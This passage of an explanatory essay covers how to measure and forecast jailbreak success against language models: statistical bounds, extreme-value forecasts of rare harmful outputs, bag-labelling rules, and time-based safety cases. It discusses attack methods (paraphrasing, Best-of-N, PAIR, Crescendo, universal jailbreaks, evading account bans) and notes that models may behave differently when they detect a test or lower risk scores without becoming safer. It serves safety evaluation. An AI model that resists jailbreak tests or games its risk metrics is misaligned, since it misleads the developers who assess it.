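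A failed campaign is more informative if the testers know how well their methods work elsewhere. In an example from Kaur, a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the chance of success against an acceptable model is instead 85%, the factor is only 1.5. Kaur suggests measuring the success rate against unsafe models on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and warns that the result will mislead if the target model behaves differently when it detects a test.

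### Methods nobody tried

A bound describes the source from which the tester drew the attempts. If that source never produces a certain kind of attack, the test won't include it, however large N is. A tester who uses only English prompts could collect a million failures without learning whether the same requests work in Zulu.

Kaur gives the extreme example of a model that fails only on prompts that make up almost none of the source the test draws from, but almost all of what people send after release. The test will probably find no failures, yet the model will nearly always fail in use. To rule this out, the tester has to assume something about how tested and untested prompts are related, and the failures don't provide that assumption.

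The gap can be large even when nobody is trying to attack the model. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, then estimated how likely each wording was to get a harmful answer. For one request, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Someone who sent the original 10,000 times would almost certainly see only failures.

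Sampling settings are part of the source too. For one prompt, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) found no harmful completions at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1.0. The paper also proposes a way to get a lower bound on p without waiting for a rare success. If the tester can see the model's token probabilities, a program can search for harmful completions and add up their exact probabilities. The total can't exceed p, because any harmful completions the search missed would add to it. This bound needs no confidence level, though it relies on the judge. A search that finds nothing gives a lower bound of zero, which is no evidence of safety.

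### Forecasting from attempts that failed

Failed attempts are more useful if the tester knows how close each came to success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this closeness to forecast model failures among far more queries than they test. Their method forecasts the effect of more queries, each with a new wording, whereas SABER, by Feng and colleagues, forecasts the effect of more attempts on each request.

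They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one completion shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal on the first try even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a billion and the other one in ten. With elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n queries, they define

worst-query risk = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

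Worst-query risk is max pooling applied to probabilities, and aggregate risk is noisy-OR with one completion per query. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 50,000, the worst-query risk is 0.002% but the aggregate risk is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

All three depend on the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest in a deployment will usually be above any in a small test. To estimate them, Jones and colleagues turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. They assume one of these, the Gumbel, for which the share S of queries that score above ψ satisfies

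ln S ≈ aψ + b

for high scores, with constants a and b. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every test query and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of queries would exceed each. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about one in 100.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points.
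4. Extend the line to one query in n. The forecast score is −(ln n + b) / a, which converts back into a probability.

In terms of p, the straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the ten highest scores imply that one query in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the line continues as follows:

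| One query in | has p above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The ten points cover only the first two rows, so the last three depend on the line staying straight. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel assumption by analogy with how a model's error falls during training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible, but experiments have to provide the real support.

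### How accurate the forecasts were

A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all from one fixed instruction. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. They divided the queries into small test sets and large deployment sets, made a forecast from each test set, and compared it with the deployment set. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

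The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Top-ten line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude of the true risk. Across all the worst-query settings, the figure was 72%. Being within one order of magnitude is a generous standard, since a forecast of 1% would pass if the true value were anywhere between 0.1% and 10%. The average error across these settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

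The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This is an advantage because underestimates are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates, though an unbiased method would underestimate about half the time.

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of the chance of a harmful answer, because many other sentences would give the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries and 100 or 500 sampled completions of each. They counted a completion as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts' average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether that query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. This method is closer to a real jailbreak test, but a keyword can appear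 in a useless answer.

All these results assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but a single jailbreak posted online can change what thousands of people send the next day. The simulated attackers were also non-adaptive. They never saw the target's replies, so they couldn't build on a query that had nearly worked, as a real attacker can. The deployments in the experiments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, so the accuracy of a forecast for billions of queries is unknown.

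### Tests and extensions in 2026

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts that people had sent to chatbots and that were labeled "toxic". They didn't repeat the original misuse experiment because that would have meant releasing potentially dangerous material. They measured risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, which is much milder than a jailbreak. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

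Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons the forecast could be too low. The true curve may bend upwards beyond the tested range, or the test may lack a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 900 queries has a 9% chance of containing one, while a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. If the test lacks the trick, its ten highest scores come from ordinary queries, and no method of drawing the line can correct for that. They also show that the usual way of assigning shares to the top ten scores tends to raise forecasts. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw relatively few underestimates, but it isn't a dependable safety margin.

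Their remedy is to train the model to reduce the forecast's error, which they measure by repeatedly splitting a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. In a game where a small Qwen model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

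Other work reduces the computation needed to measure the small probabilities themselves. Angell and colleagues estimate the total probability of all answers the judge would call harmful, rather than the probability of the fixed harmful sentence. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its own estimates, which so far cover only single tokens, could also be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

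Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of a rare event using only the model's answers. They split the event into a series of less rare ones, so that three steps with a 10% chance each give an overall chance of 0.1%. They applied this to excessively long or repetitive answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not to jailbreaks. The estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use.

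Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst-query risk on unseen queries, and the predictions were close. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to the test set and the rest to the deployment set, so the deployment set was little more than twice as large, and nearly every request had paraphrases in both. The result supports forecasts for new paraphrases of requests already tested, which are easier to make than forecasts for untested requests.

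## Whether one success should be enough

Even with independent attempts, sensible sampling settings and a perfect judge, a tester would still have to decide whether one success in 1,000 attempts should count as the model failing on that request. In the musk problem, the way molecules bind determines the rule, but a jailbreak tester has to choose one. Foulds and Frank warn that data can come naturally in bags without following the standard assumption.

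The argument for using it in jailbreak tests has four premises:

1. One harmful answer is enough to do the damage.
2. Failed attempts cost the attacker little.
3. The attacker can tell the successful attempt from the failures.
4. The attempts in the test resemble those that real attackers would make.

If all four are true, an attacker with N attempts gets what they want whenever at least one succeeds, so the bag's label matches the outcome. If any is false, a different rule may predict the outcome better.

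### Harm that takes more than one answer

The first premise is most plausible when a short answer is both complete and dangerous. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a test by AISI, the UK government's testing body, in which a chatbot at first refused. After the testers sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts, it gave them a full recipe for a lethal mixture, and its earlier refusals would not have protected anyone from a person who used that recipe.

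Many harmful tasks need more than one answer, and Foulds and Frank describe a similar problem with photographs. A program that looks for waterfalls can rely on the standard assumption, because a picture shows a waterfall if at least one segment of it does. But no single segment makes a picture a beach. In their simplified version, a picture with water and no sand shows an ocean, one with sand and no water shows a desert, and a beach needs both:

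beach = (at least one segment shows sand) and (at least one segment shows water)

Under a presence-based rule, a bag is positive if and only if it contains every required kind of instance at least once. The rule comes from a hierarchy by Weidmann and colleagues, which Foulds and Frank illustrate with keychains. In this case, a door has several different locks, and a useful keychain needs a key for each. If there is only one lock, the rule reduces to the standard assumption.

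Suppose a harmful task has three necessary parts, and attempts at them succeed 20%, 5% and 0.1% of the time. With 100 independent attempts at each part, an attacker is almost certain to get the first two but has only about a 9.5% chance of getting the third, and therefore of completing the task. If all 300 attempts form one bag, that bag is almost always positive under the standard assumption.

The standard assumption can also miss a successful attack. In the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Fable 5.1, some sessions ended in a working exploit although no single response broke the policy. A presence-based rule can catch these sessions if the tester defines the required kinds of response as parts of the task, whether or not each part looks harmful on its own.

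Some judges already break a request into parts when they score a single response. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods that all used the same underlying model. The two that agreed best with human labels were StrongREJECT, which scores components separately, and JADES, which splits the request into smaller criteria and combines their scores. This result supports scoring the parts separately, but the comparison didn't test whether an attacker could collect the parts from different responses.

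Other tasks need the same kind of help many times. A fraudster may want a fresh letter for every victim. A threshold-based rule fits these tasks better. Under this rule, a bag is positive if it contains at least a set number of instances of each required kind. In the keychain version, the door has several copies of each lock, and each key works only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success but only a 0.3% chance of at least five.

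The later successes may be much easier than the first, because the attacker can reuse a wording that worked. Hughes and colleagues found that successful wordings worked again 15% to 46% of the time. At a 30% success rate, four more successes take about 13 attempts on average, compared with 100 for the first. With a universal jailbreak, the later successes take almost no effort. The standard assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation even for repeated harm, unless the developer finds and fixes the weakness before the attacker has used it enough.

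A more general objection is that even a complete answer does no damage until somebody acts on it. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting a jailbreak's severity by how likely someone is to act on the answer, which depends on the cost of doing so. This is a good way to decide which jailbreaks matter most. But a developer can't take back an answer once someone has it, so for the most dangerous requests it makes sense to treat the answer itself as the failure.

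### What failures cost

Failed attempts are the smallest setback for someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they can automate the attempts and no provider can close their account. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

A company that hosts a model can make failed attempts slow and risky for an attacker. If it limits each account to 100 messages a day, 10,000 attempts from one account take 100 days. It can also close accounts that send suspicious requests, or report the owners to the police.

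Suppose a provider closes an account after five refusals, and opening a new one takes two hours. An attacker whose attempts succeed 1% of the time will lose about 19 accounts on average before the first success, and replacing them takes about 39 hours. At a 10% success rate, replacing lost accounts takes about three hours on average. ASR@1000 is almost 100% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the thirteenfold difference in effort.

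The last rule in Weidmann and colleagues' hierarchy, the count-based rule, adds a maximum count to the threshold rule's minimum. In the keychain version, a jailer turns away anyone who has too many keys of one type. A tester could use the rule to represent bans by requiring at least one success and no more than four refusals. But bags have no order, so if the first attempt succeeds and the next five are refused, the bag is negative even though the attacker got the answer before the ban. It is better to end the bag where the ban would happen and then apply the standard assumption.

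Another solution is to report the effort needed for the first success, as AISI does. In AISI's biological-misuse tests, the time to the first success rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours, which the UK government describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The standard assumption gives both systems the same label. If a team never succeeds, its result should be recorded as, for example, "more than 74 hours" rather than left out of the average.

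Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of requests broken against the number of attempts, and reporting computation and elapsed time separately. Attacks that make the same number of attempts can take different amounts of computation and time, because some also need a second model or a long search for each wording.

The main weakness of all these measures is that once somebody posts a jailbreak online, the next attacker may need only minutes. When a jailbreak is likely to spread, its existence may matter more than how long the first attacker took to find it.

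### A safety case based on time

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They estimate how much time the safeguards add to the novice's work and how many people the added time would deter.

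They use "misuse attempt" for a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. One such project may involve many attempts in the sense of single prompts, so "project" is the clearer word here. The developer measures the cost of getting past the safeguards as follows:

1. Experts compile a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered during the project.
2. Testers try to get the answers, in any order and with any wording. They may piece an answer together from several conversations. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer.
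3. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent.
4. The developer doesn't actually ban testers, but tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, which determines how much time to add.
5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate E(r), the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

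The next step converts this time into risk. Let p(t) be the chance that a project succeeds if the novice spends time t on it, and let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant. If E(r) is a fixed number, then

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but E(r) days later. The expected damage per year is

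a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of projects started each year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to persist. The developer calculates this with the protected assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

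In an invented example, twenty novices start a project each year. With an unprotected assistant, the project takes 30 requests at one a day and then has a 10% chance of success. If 40% of novices persist for 30 days, the expected number of successful projects is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.8 a year. If safeguards add two days per request, the project takes 90 days. If only 5% of novices persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year. Every request still gets an answer eventually, so all 30 bags stay positive under the standard assumption.

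The developer keeps testing after release because people may find and share new jailbreaks, and it promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, the risk passed the acceptable level three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which would leave enough time for the correction. A month would be too long if a jailbreak let somebody cause the harm within days.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates but warn that too much caution could produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily. They add that this kind of time-based safety case is hard to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. The first premise is most plausible in those cases, so the standard assumption is most useful there.

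### One correct answer among many wrong ones

Suppose a novice makes 100 attempts and gets 90 refusals, nine convincing but wrong answers, and one correct answer. An expert may recognise the correct answer at once, but a novice who picks one of the ten answers at random has a 10% chance of choosing it. If each answer takes two weeks to test, finding the correct one by testing them in random order takes 11 weeks on average. Under the standard assumption, the bag is positive whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

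The collective rule, which averages over all the instances, describes someone who can't tell the answers apart. Foulds and Frank also describe a weighted version, in which instance i has a weight wᵢ and a probability pᵢ of being positive:

P(bag is positive) = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Weights can represent what an attacker knows. If every response has the same weight, the result in the example is 1%, the ordinary per-attempt rate. The novice can recognise refusals, so those have a weight close to zero and the result is about 10%. An expert gives nearly all the weight to the correct answer, so the result is close to 100%, as under the standard assumption. The third premise therefore in effect assumes an attacker who is an expert or can easily check the responses.

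Some harmful outputs are easy for an attacker to check. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats hate, defamation, privacy violations, copyright infringement and sexual content as categories in which the output itself is the harm. An attacker who wants a hateful leaflet can see whether the model has written one. Computer code is also often easy to check, because the attacker can run it.

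*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) compares each response with a reference answer and classifies it as rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect or successful. This prevents a convincing but wrong answer from making the bag positive. However, a novice without the tester's reference answer may still not know which response is correct.

Clymer and colleagues discuss three ways for a test to handle wrong answers. In the most realistic, testers don't know the correct answer and are penalised heavily for each wrong submission, because a novice would lose time by acting on wrong information. In the second, they don't know the answer but can submit as often as every five minutes without penalty. In the third, they know the answer in advance. The example safety case uses the second option, as did an Anthropic bug bounty programme. This option makes the task easier than a real attacker's, because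 testers learn the score of each submission.

A novice can sometimes identify the correct answer by comparing the model's answers, consulting published sources or asking someone who knows more. Agreement between answers is a useful clue only if the model makes a different mistake each time, because a repeated mistake also produces agreement. The standard assumption is still a sensible precaution for developers who can't rule out a skilled attacker, but it overstates what a novice would gain from a bag with one correct answer among many wrong ones.

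### The determined attacker and the ordinary user

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on which users the tester has in mind. A determined attacker who gets a refusal will try again, perhaps thousands of times, but most people ask once and read the answer. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?*, point out that safety tests concentrate on dangerous capabilities and harmful tendencies, while millions of people use language models for personal advice. Someone who gets bad advice won't ask the same question repeatedly to see whether the answer was typical.

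For users who each ask a question once, the average rate is the right measure. If a million people do this and 0.1% of answers are harmful, about 1,000 people get a harmful answer. At 0.01%, about 100 do. Under the standard assumption, a bag containing all million conversations would almost certainly be positive at either rate.

The MLCommons benchmark averages over all responses from eight open-weight models to 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. The testers sent each request unaltered and then in versions produced by known jailbreak methods. They sent no follow-up messages and made no retries based on earlier replies. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the unaltered requests to 18.65% under attack. If every request went through all 11 attacks in the published results, the any-success rate for the same responses could be anywhere from 18.65% to 100%.

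Neither rate is an estimate for everyday conversation, because all the requests are harmful and the benchmark's designers kept only those that had drawn unsafe responses from at least two of 12 models. The judge also makes errors. In a set of human-labelled responses, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because such a judge would, on average, flag at least 37.9% of any model's responses, even if all of them were safe. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

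The average success rate across attacks understates the risk from a determined attacker. If one of 11 attacks works on a request and the attacker has time to try them all, the ten failures don't matter. But the tester still has to choose attempts that such an attacker would make, which rules out near-copies like those in the early experiments of *Depth, Not Breadth*.

The division between the two groups isn't sharp. Someone in distress who asks about self-harm may rephrase the question three or four times without intending to attack the model. For them, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a few attempts matters more than the average or the result after 10,000 attempts. A developer can report all three measures from the same log if the test includes realistic prompts of each kind.

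### Requiring every attempt to succeed

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting a jailbreak only if every attempt succeeds, whereas the standard assumption requires just one success. They give the example of a prompt that succeeded in only five of ten tries, although its attack method had a published success rate of 80%.

Suppose a prompt gets k verdicts, with rⱼ equal to 1 if verdict j is "harmful" and 0 otherwise. The prompt counts as a success only if

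r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k = 1

If the verdicts on k attempts are independent and each is "harmful" with probability p, all k are "harmful" with probability p^k. The all-success rate over a list of requests is the average of p^k. As k grows, this rate approaches the share of requests on which the attack never fails, while the any-success rate approaches the share on which the attack ever works.

Researchers who test AI agents already used a similar rule. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that deal with customers, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task. The older pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. The estimate of pass@k uses the same counting method as ASR@N. From n trials with c successes, the estimate of pass^k for one task is

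pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded.

*τ-bench* associates pass@k with jobs such as programming, where a test can identify the working solution, and pass^k with jobs such as customer service, where every customer needs a good result. *AgentWorld* (2026) shows how much the two measures can differ. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials has a pass@8 of 100% and a pass^8 of 2.2%. For graded scores, *Claw-Eval* (2026) bases pass@k on whether the highest score reaches the pass mark and pass^k on whether the lowest does.

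Requiring every attempt to succeed, rather than just one, is a stricter test of an agent doing a task but a more lenient test of a model resisting jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak is a failure for the model.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two judges. They applied the rule at two stages. During the search, an attack could keep a prompt only if k separate responses to it were all harmful. During the final evaluation, a prompt counted only if the judge returned k harmful verdicts.

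Raising k from 1 to 10 in the final evaluation lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks kept the same ranking. Raising k from 1 to 10 during the search, while still requiring ten verdicts at the end, increased success rates by 12 to 30 points because the search had already discarded many unreliable prompts.

The drop in the success rate seems to measure how often the judge gave different verdicts on the same response, although the paper's abstract presents it as the result of requiring a prompt to succeed more than once. When the judge's temperature was zero, the success rate was exactly the same for one verdict as for ten. If the ten verdicts had been about ten new responses from the model, some prompts would almost certainly have failed at least once, even with a consistent judge. The stricter search is more relevant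 to whether a prompt works repeatedly, because it used new responses.

The size of the experiment is unclear. The appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts, but the main text refers to a set of ten, in which one changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points. The models are also open-weight, with fairly limited safety training, and Monteuuis and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply to commercial models.

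The all-attempts rule tests whether a particular prompt works reliably. This is useful to an attacker who wants to reuse or sell the prompt, and to a developer who needs a dependable example for testing a fix. But the rule is a poor measure of a model's safety. A prompt that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, yet an attacker who needs one answer will usually get it on the first try.

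### One log under every rule

The invented log below shows how much the choice of rule matters. It covers five requests with ten attempts each, and each request is for a task with two necessary parts. A marks correct help with the first part, B correct help with the second, w a convincing but wrong answer, and a dash a refusal.

| Request | Attempts 1 to 10 | First success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – – – – – – – A – – | attempt 8 |
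| 2 | – A – – B – – – – – | attempt 2 |
| 3 | w w A w w B w w w w | attempt 3 |
| 4 | A – B – A – – B – – | attempt 1 |
| 5 | A B A B A – B A B A | attempt 1 |

If correct help with either part counts as a success, 18 of the 50 attempts succeeded, or 36%. The rules label the requests as follows, with a plus sign for a positive bag:

| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
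| Standard: at least one success | + | + | + | + | + | 100% |
| Presence: both parts appear | – | + | + | + | + | 80% |
| Threshold: each part appears at least twice | – | – | – | + | + | 40% |
| Count: both parts appear, at most four refusals | – | – | + | – | + | 40% |
| Collective: more than half of attempts succeed | – | – | – | – | + | 20% |
| Collective, ignoring refusals | + | + | – | + | + | 80% |
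| All attempts succeed | – | – | – | – | – | 0% |

Suppose the developer will release the model only if fewer than half of the requests are positive. The developer would hold it back under the standard rule, the presence rule, and the version of the collective rule that ignores refusals, and would release it under the other four rules. If help with one part is already dangerous, the standard assumption is the right basis for the decision. If an attacker needs both parts, request 1 is no longer a reason for delay, but the other four positive requests still are.

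The developer could also close accounts after five refusals. On request 1, this would stop the attacker before the first success, unless they opened another account. On request 2, the attacker would have both parts after only three refusals, although the count rule labels the bag negative because more refusals came later. On request 3, the ban wouldn't take effect because the model never refused. The protection there comes from the wrong answers, which may mislead a novice but not an expert.

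The standard assumption labels all five requests the same, so it doesn't help a developer who has time to fix only one choose between them. Ranking them by the share of successful attempts puts request 5 clearly first, with nine successes in ten attempts. The all-attempts rule wouldn't count request 5 as a jailbreak, because one attempt failed.
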